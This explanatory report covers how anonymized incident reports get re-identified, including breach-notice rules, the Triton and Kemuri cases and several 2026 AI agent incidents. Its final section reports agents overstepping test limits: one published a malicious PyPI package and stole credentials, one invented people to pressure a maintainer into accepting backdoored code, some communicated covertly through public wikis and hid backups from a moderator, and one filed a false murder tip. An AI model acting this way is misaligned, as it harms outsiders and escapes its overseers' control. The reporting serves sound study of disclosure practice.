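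A report that withholds the model's name but quotes a long stretch of its reasoning may therefore reveal the developer and make the deployer easier to find. If readers recognized Model M from a transcript, the list of candidates for the invented insurer would shrink from a dozen to about five.

The classifier would be less reliable on an agent's transcript than on these chat answers. Much of a transcript consists of commands, which the model does not write in its usual style, and tool results, which it does not write at all. The classifier also had only five models to choose from, so it would have to attribute an unreleased prototype's transcript to one of them. It might pick a related model from the same developer or a competitor's model that had nothing to do with the incident.

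### Do results about people apply to companies?

None of these experiments with language models tried to identify an unnamed company, so their success rates do not transfer directly. The scientists were identifiable because they had published papers about the projects they described in their interviews, whereas few companies publish accounts of their own agents' failures. A searcher might find a supplier's brochure praising the insurer's claims agent, or a job advertisement that mentions Model M. These would show that the insurer runs such an agent, but not that the agent wrongly denied claims in March.

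On the other hand, companies leave official records that most people don't, because they apply for licenses, win public contracts, appear in court and answer to regulators. The Swiss drug cases show how quickly a name can emerge when one of these records covers the same dispute. There are also far fewer large companies than people. Lermen and colleagues point out that matching gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Their search step covered thousands of profiles, while a searcher who knows the insurer's sector and size starts with about 40 companies.

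Whether an outside record of the same event exists probably matters more than whether the target is a person or a company. Press coverage, for example, explains most of the successful attacks on Evert's prominent cases. In the insurer's case, the publisher should therefore check whether patients have complained in public, whether a regulator has opened a file that it will later publish, and whether the tool's supplier has announced the faulty update. If none of these has happened, a stranger has little to link the report to, although the insurer's staff and patients will still recognize it.

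Those answers can change after publication. Li expects more of the interviews to become identifiable as the scientists publish work that was unfinished when they spoke. A lawsuit against the insurer could make the dates and the count public two years later, and by then several databases will hold copies of the anonymized report.

Each attempt costs a few dollars, so the publisher can afford to test its own draft on an agent with web search, provided that the service keeps the draft confidential. The publisher knows the right answer, so it can tell a correct match from a wrong one. It should run the test several times. Li, for example, repeated her searches until they produced no new high-confidence matches.

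### Wrong matches

A searcher who names the wrong company harms one that was not involved. The experiments give some idea of how often this might happen. The table counts only definite answers that another person or the researchers themselves checked.

| Test | Answers checked | Correct | Wrong or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories and hospital records (Sweeney) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden items in German rulings (Deuber and colleagues) | 294 | 262 | 32 (11%) |
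| Scientists' interviews (Li) | 7 | 6 | 1 (14%) |
| Scientists' interviews (Lermen and colleagues) | 11 | 9 | 2 (18%) |
| Hacker News users (Lermen and colleagues) | 251 | 226 | 25 (10%) |

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The law students rated their confidence at 5.4 out of 6 on average, yet about one in nine of their checkable answers was wrong. Deuber and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in legal knowledge and careless reading of sources. The model also gave its highest confidence rating to Li's unproven case. The scientist's main project was probably still unpublished, and the model had found earlier papers by much the same group. That may well have been the right group, but a searcher could just as easily settle on a rival group with similar interests.

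Evert's attackers made mistakes that would be easy to repeat with an incident report. They wrongly matched an insurer's disguised name to a real insurer with a similar name. They also found press coverage of an accident that closely resembled one in a ruling, with dates exactly one month apart. Readers who know that publishers sometimes shift dates could easily mistake such a coincidence for confirmation. A publisher who moves the insurer's incident from March to April may also direct suspicion at another insurer that had a real failure in April.

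These error rates would probably be higher for incident reports. Every Hacker News user in the test had a LinkedIn profile to find, but many agent incidents have left no public trace, and any company named for one of those would be wrong. Suppose someone runs the same agent on 100 anonymized incident reports, of which only 20 describe an event with a public record. At the Hacker News rates, it would correctly identify about 13 of the 20 companies. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated method should not guess wrongly more often on harder cases. If they are right, the agent would name the wrong company in about seven of the 100 reports, so more than a third of the companies it named would be wrong. If it guessed wrongly in 20% of the reports without a public record, more than half would be wrong.

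A searcher can avoid most of these errors by requiring stronger evidence, but will then find fewer companies. A newspaper that fears a libel suit has good reason to accept that tradeoff, but an investor who sells an insurer's shares on a hunch doesn't, nor does someone posting anonymously online.

Removing details from the report makes correct matches rarer, but it can make wrong ones more common, because more companies fit the details that remain. For example, a reader could rule out an insurer whose agent was switched off that week if the report gave the exact dates, but not if it said only "the first quarter."

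The publisher cannot easily correct a wrong guess once it is circulating. If the publisher denies wrong guesses but declines to comment on the right one, its silence reveals the name. So it has to refuse to comment on every guess from the start, even when a newspaper has accused the wrong insurer. That insurer would have to clear itself, perhaps by opening its March claims records to an auditor.

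## What breach disclosure names and what it conceals

A company that loses personal data often has to report the breach, and several US authorities publish these notices under the company's name. Security firms and regulators also publish accounts and statistics about many of the same breaches without naming anyone. A reader who finds both can connect them and identify the company.

### Notices that name the company

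The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to US health insurers, hospitals and clinics, and to contractors that handle their patients' data. If one of them exposes the health information of 500 or more people, it must notify the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days of discovering the breach. The department posts the organization's name, state and type (such as "health plan") on a public website, along with the number of people affected, the date of the notice and the kind of breach. Organizations report smaller breaches once a year, and these do not appear on the website.

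Every state requires companies to notify residents whose personal data they have exposed, and some attorneys general put the notices online. One Verizon entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* gives the company's street address, the name of its outside lawyer and the number of people affected, 63,206. Only 82 of them lived in Maine, but that was enough for the state to publish the national total. The entry also includes the date Verizon notified them, 7 February 2024, and a copy of the letter. Some entries have gaps, such as another company's, which lists 121 affected Maine residents but no national total.

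Companies with listed shares must also report some incidents to investors. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has covered "material" cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can omit technical details that would hamper its response. It must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That decision can come weeks after the incident, so the filing date is a poor guide to when the incident happened.

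### Reports that leave the name out

Verizon's investigators work for hundreds of companies and public agencies. Since 2008, Verizon has published a yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* based on their cases and on data from other contributors. It tells contributors to leave out anything that could identify the organizations or people involved. The report had more than 70 contributors by 2016, according to Verizon's *Data breach digest* (2016), a companion volume of case studies.

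The contributors describe incidents in a shared coding scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). A VERIS record covers the actors behind an incident, their actions, the assets they affected, and the harm to those assets' confidentiality, integrity or availability. It gives the victim's industry as a NAICS code, the classification the Census Bureau uses. It gives the victim's number of employees as one of eight bands: 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 25,000, 25,001 to 50,000, 50,001 to 100,000, and over 100,000. The field for the victim's name is optional.

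An industry code hides a company better when the publisher prints fewer of its digits. Verizon's chart of attacks by industry uses only the first two, which puts a health insurer under 52, finance and insurance, with banks and brokers. The full code, 524114, would leave only health insurers. Employee bands protect the largest companies less, because an insurer with 6,000 employees shares its band with every insurer between 1,001 and 10,000, while one with 120,000 shares its band with very few.

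VERIS also leaves out most of what other deployers would want to know about an agent. It sorts actors into outsiders, business partners and insiders, who are employees, contractors and interns. A coder who had to fit the invented insurer's agent into these categories would probably record an internal error at a US financial company with 1,001 to 10,000 employees. That record would hide the insurer well, but it would omit that the agent misread a code and that the monitor failed to count denials.

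Pustozerova and colleagues nevertheless recommend VERIS as a model for the coarse categories they want public reports on agents to use instead of free text. They warn that an unusual combination of categories can still identify a company, and that someone could abuse the publication rules by filing false reports. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of agent incidents at insurers only when there are at least three. One insurer files two false reports, and the regulator publishes a total of three. The insurer subtracts its own two and learns that there was one real incident. If it knows of only one other insurer that runs agents, it can also identify the company that had the incident.

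Regulators' sector statistics can reveal which company was breached. Australia's privacy regulator groups breaches by sector and by the number of people affected. Australia has about 27 million people, so a band for breaches affecting more than ten million will rarely contain more than one, and most readers will remember it from the news.

Security firms' case studies are more useful to other companies than coded records, but riskier for the victim. Verizon produced its digest to tell the stories behind what it called "color-by-numbers" data. Telling a story requires a sequence of events, a cause and a setting, and a searcher can compare these details with a breach notice that names the victim.

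### Connecting a notice to an anonymized account

Suppose the insurer's agent had made a different mistake and mailed 1,840 patients' denial letters to the wrong addresses between 3 and 5 March. The letters contain health information, so HIPAA applies. If the insurer discovers the error on 5 March, it must notify the department by 4 May. In April, someone publishes an anonymized account that gives the sector, the dates and the count. In May, the department's website lists a health plan that disclosed the information of 1,840 people, and a reader of both can identify the insurer in the April account.

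An exact victim count can nearly identify a breach on its own. Suppose the website gains 700 breaches a year and half of them affect between 500 and 5,000 people. If those 350 are spread evenly across the 4,500 possible numbers, the chance that another breach has exactly 1,840 victims is about 8%. If the account instead says "about 2,000", which a reader takes to mean 1,500 to 2,499, about 78 breaches fit. But if one in eight breaches is at a health plan, knowing the sector leaves about ten, and also knowing the month of the notice leaves about one. Rounding the count therefore protects the insurer only if the account is also vague about the sector or the timing.

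The link can fail if the notice gives the wrong number of victims. Some organizations enter 500 or 501 on the department's website as a placeholder until they have counted the victims, and others correct the figure months later. Someone who searches before the correction might miss the match, but the corrected notice stays online for later searches.

As in the study of hospital records, anyone who matches the anonymized account to the notice can link the name in the notice to everything in the account, including that no one checked the agent's letters for three days.

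Ransomware gangs also name breached companies. They often copy a company's files before encrypting them, and then threaten to release the copies. If the company does not pay, the gang may name it on a leak site, usually with a date and some sample files. The listing can appear before the company has notified anyone, and no legal deadline or threshold applies to it. In November 2023 a gang called ALPHV listed the software company MeridianLink and complained to the SEC that the company had not reported the breach under Item 1.05, although the requirement had not yet taken effect.

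Leak sites are unreliable evidence on their own, because gangs exaggerate and make mistakes. In June 2024 the gang LockBit claimed to have stolen data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files came from a commercial bank, Evolve Bank & Trust. A searcher who matched an anonymized case study to that listing would have named the wrong institution. Leak sites also matter less for most agent incidents than for ransomware, since no gang is involved when, for example, an insurer's own agent makes an error. They become relevant if an attacker hijacks an agent to steal data.

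### Triton: an unnamed plant with a public outage

The Triton case began with two unexplained shutdowns at a Saudi refinery, whose name became public in stages. Intruders had placed malware in the refinery's safety controllers, which stop the plant when conditions become dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) dates the first shutdown to 2 June 2017. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery a week later. On 4 August the malware triggered six controllers, and the refinery stopped for another ten days.

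| Date | Publisher | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2017 | Argaam, a Saudi financial news outlet | Petro Rabigh had resolved a "brief outage" |
| 14 December 2017 | FireEye, a security firm | Malware in Triconex safety controllers had shut down operations at a "critical infrastructure organization" |
| December 2017 | Dragos, another security firm | The victim was an industrial company in the Middle East |
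| Soon afterwards | Security Affairs, a news site | The target was in Saudi Arabia |
| 23 October 2018 | FireEye | A Moscow research institute was linked to the attack |
| Early 2019 | Julian Gutmanis, an investigator | A firsthand account of the response, without the plant's name |
| 7 March 2019 | E&E News, an energy news service | The plant was Petro Rabigh |

The first entry contained the name four months before the public heard of any malware. It did not mention an attack, and refineries have outages for many reasons, so nobody had reason to examine it closely. FireEye's description could have fit thousands of organizations, but Dragos then added the region, and Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* added the country. With those details, a searcher could have looked for industrial sites in Saudi Arabia that had recently shut down without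 explanation.

It isn't clear how much the outage story helped identify the refinery. E&E News relied on public information, non-public documents, and interviews, many with people who would not be named. Besides the refinery's own staff, people at three other organizations had worked on the case: the state oil company Saudi Aramco, which owned part of the refinery and sent investigators; FireEye, which the refinery hired; and Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers. Even on stage, Gutmanis declined to name the plant or his employer. But the refinery's anonymity depended on everyone else who knew being equally careful, and it lasted just under 15 months after FireEye's first publication.

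The make of the controllers was the detail other plants needed most, because they had to know which equipment to check. It also narrowed the possible victims to Schneider Electric's customers. According to E&E News, Petro Rabigh was a showcase for the supplier, which had won a contract there in the late 2000s. FireEye could hardly have left out the make without making its warning useless. An exact tool chain poses the same problem in an agent incident report.

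In its headline, Security Affairs correctly identified the victim's country but blamed Iran for the attack. FireEye later traced much of the attackers' activity to the Moscow institute, and the US government eventually charged a Russian. The wrong guess about the attacker spread as easily as the correct guess about the victim's location, and readers at the time had no way to tell which was sound.

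Some later publications still withheld the company's name. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, gives the suspected victim only as "Saudi Arabia" in its list of state-sponsored attacks. Idaho National Laboratory names Petro Rabigh in the title of its study, but the study relied on public reports, so it does not independently confirm what E&E News found. The study estimates the lost revenue at $938,000 and lists 41 warning signs from before the August shutdown, including 14 that staff were more likely than usual to notice. Other plants can learn from these signs without knowing the company's name or its losses. The laboratory also replaced the refinery's job titles with general job categories, partly to keep individual staff anonymous. A report can therefore protect the people involved even after the company has been publicly identified.

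### Kemuri: a disguise that seems to have held

In its 2016 digest, Verizon described an intrusion at a water utility that it called Kemuri Water Company. The intruders got in through the website where customers paid their bills, stole customer records and reached the system that controlled the water. They changed the amount of treatment chemicals at least twice. Alerts let the staff reverse the changes quickly, with little effect on customers.

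Nobody appears to have publicly identified the utility. The Register's *Water treatment plant hacked, chemical mix changed for tap supplies* (2016) noted when the story broke that Verizon had withheld the location. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) and *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) still did not name the utility.

Verizon changed other details as well as removing the name. The *Data breach digest* warns that its writers took "some creative license" with details including names, places, the number of stolen records and the financial losses. These are the details most likely to appear also in a notice or news story that names the victim, so changing them breaks the link between the two. By contrast, FireEye's account of Triton was vague but true, so readers could combine it with each new clue from another publisher.

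The changes also make the story less reliable. Its figure for stolen records, for example, is useless to anyone studying how large such breaches are. Verizon's press release for the digest, *Get a behind-the-scenes look at cyber investigations*, lists the same four changes and says that everything else came straight from the company's case files. The digest itself says that the changes were not limited to those four, which protects the utility better but gives readers less reason to trust the technical account.

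Other writers have since added errors. The Register linked the attackers to Syria and reported that they had used phishing and SQL injection, a way of sending commands to a database through a web form. In Verizon's digest, those details appear on a summary card about politically motivated hacking in general, which draws on three years of its cases. The card does not list utilities among the usual targets, and the story about Kemuri mentions neither Syria nor those two methods. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* describes the attackers as state-sponsored, but Verizon's story does not mention a state and reports no clear motive.

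Sources disagree about how many utilities were involved. *Visibility, Monitoring, and Critical Infrastructure Security*, a 2021 analysis by the security firm DomainTools, describes Kemuri as several utilities combined under one pseudonym, whereas Verizon's text describes a single customer. A composite would be harder to identify because no real utility would match the whole story. But readers might draw the wrong lesson, since they could not tell whether the failures occurred together at one utility.

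The fact that one utility has not been identified is weak evidence that altering details works. The Kemuri attack caused no visible shutdown and attracted far less interest than Triton, so few people may have looked. The two cases suggest that a publisher should worry most about incidents with effects that outsiders can see. If the insurer had caught the wrongful denials before mailing them, no patient or clinic would hold a record that a searcher could find.

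### Anonymity by law: CIRCIA

Many utilities prefer to say nothing about breaches. The head of a water industry group told Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, that some fear hackers would learn how to attack them. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires many such organizations to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) but promises them anonymity in public. When CISA shares information from the reports with infrastructure operators or the general public, it "shall anonymize the victim who reported the information," according to FindLaw's *6 U.S.C. § 681e*. CISA must also publish how often it has demanded information or issued subpoenas, and it must anonymize any victim information there too, according to the official text at GovInfo, a government archive.

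CIRCIA's anonymization clause covers the victim who reported the incident, but does not mention a supplier or customer who appears in the same report. It also sets no test for whether the anonymization has worked. CISA could replace a utility's name with "a large water utility in the Southwest" and arguably comply, even if only a few utilities fit that description. CIRCIA does not remove a company's name from a state's breach website or an SEC filing, so the same attack could appear anonymously in a CISA bulletin and under the company's name elsewhere.

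CIRCIA also bars anyone from using a report, or any document created solely to prepare it, as evidence in a trial. But according to the official text at GovInfo, other records, such as a company's ordinary logs, remain open to discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

None of these reporting duties applied to private companies in late 2026, because CISA had not finished the rule that puts them into effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. In July 2026 it was aiming to finish in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October and that the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes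 effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and others may do so voluntarily. Under the rule, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

CIRCIA would probably not cover the insurer's wrongful denials even then, because nobody gained unauthorized access to its systems. It could cover an incident where someone hijacked a power company's agent, or where an agent under test broke into a hospital's systems.

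### Checking for other duties before writing

The publisher of an agent incident report should first check whether another disclosure duty will make the name public, and when. This depends on what the agent did and whose data it accessed.

| What the agent did | Who may have to give notice | Where the name may appear | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed 1,840 patients' letters to the wrong addresses | The insurer | The health department's website and state websites | Within 60 days of discovery for the department; state deadlines vary |
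| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions and sent out a listed retailer's customer records | The retailer | State websites, and Form 8-K if the incident is material | State deadlines vary; four business days after the retailer decides that it is material |
| Broke into an outside company during a test and copied its customers' data | The affected party | State websites | Usually counted from when the affected party finds out |
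| Wrongly denied 1,840 claims | Nobody, under these rules | A lawsuit or an insurance regulator's file | Unpredictable |

The third row is easy to overlook because the duty falls on the affected party, a company that the publisher may barely know. That company might publish a notice under its own name a month after the deployer described it only by sector and size. If the notice mentions an AI company's security test, it could also reveal the deployer. Before finalizing the wording of its report, the publisher should therefore ask the affected party which notices it expects to file.

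One incident can trigger several reporting duties with different deadlines. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a 2026 panel on reporting rules, makes this point about utilities, which may owe reports to several federal agencies that each define an incident differently. The White House's cyber director said in September that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Harmonization might spare companies some paperwork, but it would not change what the states publish.

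AI-specific reporting duties may expose less. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which Pustozerova and colleagues discuss, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to authorities rather than to the public. As with California's SB 53, officials can learn the name without newspapers learning it. The duty depends on harm, so it can apply to an agent's mistake that no breach law covers. It does not apply to a break-in that causes none of the harms the act lists, even if a breach law would cover it.

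If a breach notice naming the company is coming, the report's anonymity will be temporary at best. The publisher can ask the company to agree to being named, which would let the report give exact dates and products. It can wait for the notice, but other deployers may be running the same faulty tool in the meantime. Or it can publish at once and leave out the date, the count and anything else that would also appear in the notice. Some readers are still likely to make the connection, so the report should include only statements that the publisher would be willing to make about the company by name.

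A list of legal disclosure duties will not identify everyone who might make an incident public. On 5 February 2021, operators at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw someone remotely raise the level of a caustic chemical and reversed the change. County officials announced the incident three days later, according to DomainTools. An expert told Krebs on Security that the public knew about it only because of the local sheriff. Before promising a company anonymity, a publisher should find out which police forces and public agencies already know about the incident and whether they plan to announce it.

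## How unnamed parties in the 2026 agent incidents became known

Most of the organizations left unnamed in 2026 reports on agent incidents were affected parties. The deployers, mainly AI laboratories and evaluators, published under their own names but withheld the names of the parties their agents had reached. One affected party became publicly known within a day, while others apparently remain unnamed months later. In another incident, outsiders traced OpenAI's agents before OpenAI, the deployer, had published anything.

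### A police department named within a day

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

Anthropic's report of 9 October described several incidents on government websites without naming the agencies. It described the agency in this incident only as a police department. The United States has thousands of police departments, so this one was hard to identify from that description alone. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story dated 10 October, named the department and the website and quoted a police statement.

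It isn't clear who first named the police, because the story attributes its account to both the authorities and Anthropic. The police may have come forward or answered a reporter who had already learned the name from someone else.

According to the statement, the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They also spoke of "real victims, grieving families". A police force that receives a false murder tip has good reason to say publicly that it did not act on it, whatever the developer would prefer.

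Rewording the report could not have prevented this, because the department knew what had happened on its own website and nothing suggests that it had agreed not to disclose it. Before publishing, Anthropic could have asked each agency whether it planned to comment, and included fewer details about those that did not.

Other agencies were not publicly identified. The same report described a model that submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before that step, and Fortune calls the website "undisclosed". Each agency knew about its own case, and Anthropic had briefed the White House on the federal, state and local cases, so a fair number of officials knew the names. Apart from the Philadelphia police, none of the agencies appears to have spoken publicly.

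### An identified package and an unidentified company

Anthropic's report of 30 July left three breached organizations unnamed. It gave no sector, size or country for two of them, but described the third as a security company that routinely installs software packages from PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, and scans them for malware.

The incident began in a security test that was supposed to have no internet access. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which it treated as part of the simulation. Anthropic reported that the package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was the security company's scanner. The package's hidden code stole credentials from the scanner, and the agent used them to get further into the company's systems. The agent had not targeted the company and had no information about it when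 it uploaded the package.

The report omitted the date and the names of the company and the package. It could not easily have omitted the sector, because the incident's main lesson is that companies that scan packages should not keep valuable credentials on machines that run unknown code. But naming the sector also gave readers a starting point for guessing the company.

People immediately began guessing which organizations the report described. On 31 July, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that several people had asked whether his company, StepSecurity, was the one in the report. He agreed that the description fitted StepSecurity, as well as many other vendors. The company had asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not one of the three organizations.

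That answer was fair to StepSecurity, whose customers might otherwise have worried about their own data, but it also made the anonymity set smaller. If 20 vendors fit the description equally well, each has a 5% chance of being the victim. If ten of them publish such a letter, the chance for each of the others doubles to 10%. If 18 do, it rises to 50%. A vendor's own denial would have less effect because the real victim could issue one too, whereas Anthropic knows who the victim is.

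Refusing to comment on any guess would have protected the victim better but would have left StepSecurity under suspicion. A publisher that plans to clear innocent companies should warn the real victim first.

#### The wrong package

Other readers tried to identify the package. The security firm Corgea (2026) named what it considered a likely match and reported that another firm, Aikido, had independently reached the same conclusion. This package stole credentials during installation, as Anthropic had described, and malware catalogs had listed it weeks before the report. Its name also contained the word "Anthropic", but that was weak evidence because Anthropic had explained that the agent took its package name from a fictional company's instructions.

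Both firms identified the wrong package. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they worked from the same report and largely the same public catalogs. The package they chose had gone online on 14 June, while the agent uploaded the real one on 18 July. Anthropic had said only that the earliest of its incidents dated to April, which was compatible with both dates. An exact date would have ruled out the wrong package. Corgea had warned readers that the match was plausible but unconfirmed.

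The mistake mattered because Corgea advised companies to search their systems for the package it had named. That package was also malicious, so the search was worth doing. But a company that had run the agent's package would have found nothing and might have concluded that it was safe. Anthropic's report contains almost no information about the owners of the other 14 systems, who may have needed the package's name most.

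OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, dates from 18 July, the day of the package's upload. Security tools that use the database could therefore flag the package twelve days before Anthropic's report. The public record already described the malware but did not yet connect it to Anthropic.

#### The right package

An outsider made that connection, apparently within weeks. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), describes an online group that looks for traces of AI agents. On 6 September, a member posted that he had probably identified the package and thought he had written this up in a document about a month earlier. If he remembered correctly, he had the answer in early August, about a week after Anthropic's report. Asked how he had found it, he said he had used AI.

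Hakan checked the claim against public records and concluded that it was right, although the records did not match Anthropic's account exactly. They showed 19 downloads on the day, while Anthropic reported 15 systems. One system can download a package more than once, which might explain the difference. The records also showed that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes, while Anthropic's account said "roughly one hour".

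Since 9 September, the entry in OSV has included a statement that Anthropic's agent created the package. On 14 September, *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reported that a security expert in Vienna had discovered the malware and warned others about it. Hakan's own newspaper story appeared two days later.

None of this identified the security company. Hakan names the package but not the victim, and OSV's entry doesn't include the victim's name either. On 10 September, Gooding (2026) still called the company only "a security vendor" in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*. The AI Incident Database still lists the victims as unidentified companies.

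Public download statistics show how many times a package was downloaded, but not by whom. A searcher who had identified the package therefore still could not link it to the company. Anthropic and the company could reveal the link, but both had reasons to keep it private.

Identifying the package still weakened the company's anonymity somewhat, because it revealed the date that Anthropic had left out. Someone who had heard about a break-in at the company could now compare the dates and recognize the company in Anthropic's report. Even when a publisher removes a detail to protect one party, readers can sometimes find it in a record about something else.

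#### The transcripts Anthropic kept back

Anthropic agreed to publish only one transcript, from the run that produced the package. The company said it was "unable to release more transcripts at this time", to protect the affected organizations, but would try to release the others later. The published transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to Hakan.

The record of this run was probably the easiest of the three to release safely, because for much of it the agent was building and publishing a package and had not yet reached a real company. In the other two incidents, the agent attacked a particular company's systems directly, so names and addresses would have appeared throughout the record.

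Withholding the other transcripts made it harder for readers to check Anthropic's explanation of the incidents, which changed between July and September. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what people intend. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a September assessment contradicted this account and added a fourth incident. According to Gooding's article, the new diagnosis for the PyPI attack was biased reasoning and recklessness. Outsiders could compare that diagnosis with a published transcript, but for the other incidents they had only Anthropic's summaries.

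METR, the independent evaluator, had access to much more information. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gave METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. METR could therefore question the diagnosis without Anthropic having to identify the victims publicly.

### An open-source project and the traces AISI removed

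On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, reports that agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

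AISI named itself, the models and GitHub, and dated the agents' activity to within four days. It withheld the names of the open-source project and its maintainers. Naming such a project often identifies a person too, because many maintainers work alone and under their own names. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that the developers the agent had researched had no connection to AISI or its test.

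The agent made the attempt in public by submitting its code as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can usually read and discuss on a public project. Anyone who found the discussion would have seen the project's name on the same page and would have needed no other source to identify it.

Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done, worked with it to remove what they had left behind, and helped notify the users the model had contacted. Publishers normally protect a party by editing their own report, but AISI also reduced the outside information that readers could compare with the report.

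This method requires the platform's cooperation and cannot erase what people have already read or copied. According to The Hacker News, a bystander had publicly warned that the code was malicious. That person and anyone who followed the discussion presumably remember the project.

Removing the traces also prevents outside researchers from comparing AISI's account with the original posts. Removal is easier to justify if the publisher keeps a full copy and lets someone independent examine it. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, though the two were still working out the scope.

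Nobody appears to have publicly named the project. AISI and Anthropic published longer analyses in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) still referred only to "a real GitHub maintainer" on 25 October, almost twelve weeks after the first report. The maintainers could identify the project at any time by describing what happened to them, as the Philadelphia police did.

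### A deployer traced from its agents' edits

In the wiki incident, the affected website was publicly visible but the deployer was unknown. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used public wikis, which any visitor can edit, to exchange answers to research tasks that OpenAI had set them. There was no report at first, and OpenAI did not tell the public until September.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the sequence:

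| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents made test edits on one wiki |
| 24 May | Agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers |
| 2 June | A moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam |
| 16 June | A week of about 13,000 edits began |
| 22 June | The activity stopped |
| 1–2 July | Agents made a last burst of edits |
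| 4 September | Four researchers and the news agency Reuters published their findings |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledged the incident |

The moderator saw the evidence three months before the public learned who was responsible. To someone who maintains an old wiki, a pile of links looks like ordinary spam. The agents noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names that would sort last.

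After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the researcher Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues wondered whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to suggest kinds of website that such agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included old wikis, and the search led them to DSEWiki. Most searchers start from a description of an unnamed party, but these researchers found a record first and then worked out whose agents had made it.

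The edits showed what the agents had done, but not what OpenAI knew about it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four said that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

The Star's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported OpenAI's response the next day. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, points out that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not explain in its statement what it had known or when. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behavior and said it was developing one.

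Willison could not understand why a company would try to hide an incident when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. OpenAI could control its own logs and, to some extent, its staff, but it could not take back what its agents had written on other people's pages. An insurer whose agent sends letters to patients cannot take those letters back either, but nobody can search them all at once.

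A regulator may also have known before the public did. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Outsiders may therefore have discovered the incident even though officials kept it secret, or the report may have arrived after the news, when there was nothing left to keep secret.

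Nolan reports that two members of the US Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that one of the members later said the company had refused to answer.

### Wikimedia searches its own records

Reports like these led the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, to look for agents on its own websites. The foundation published its findings on 5 October and identified OpenAI as the deployer. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to edit Wikipedia pages, though the edits were never published, and tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. They also tried and failed to use a public note-taking tool in the same way.

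Wikimedia was less certain about other agents that took notes about their tasks, describing them as "likely" OpenAI's. It also counted millions of automated requests, which it thought might have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that the agents had coordinated with each other on its websites or stolen information. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

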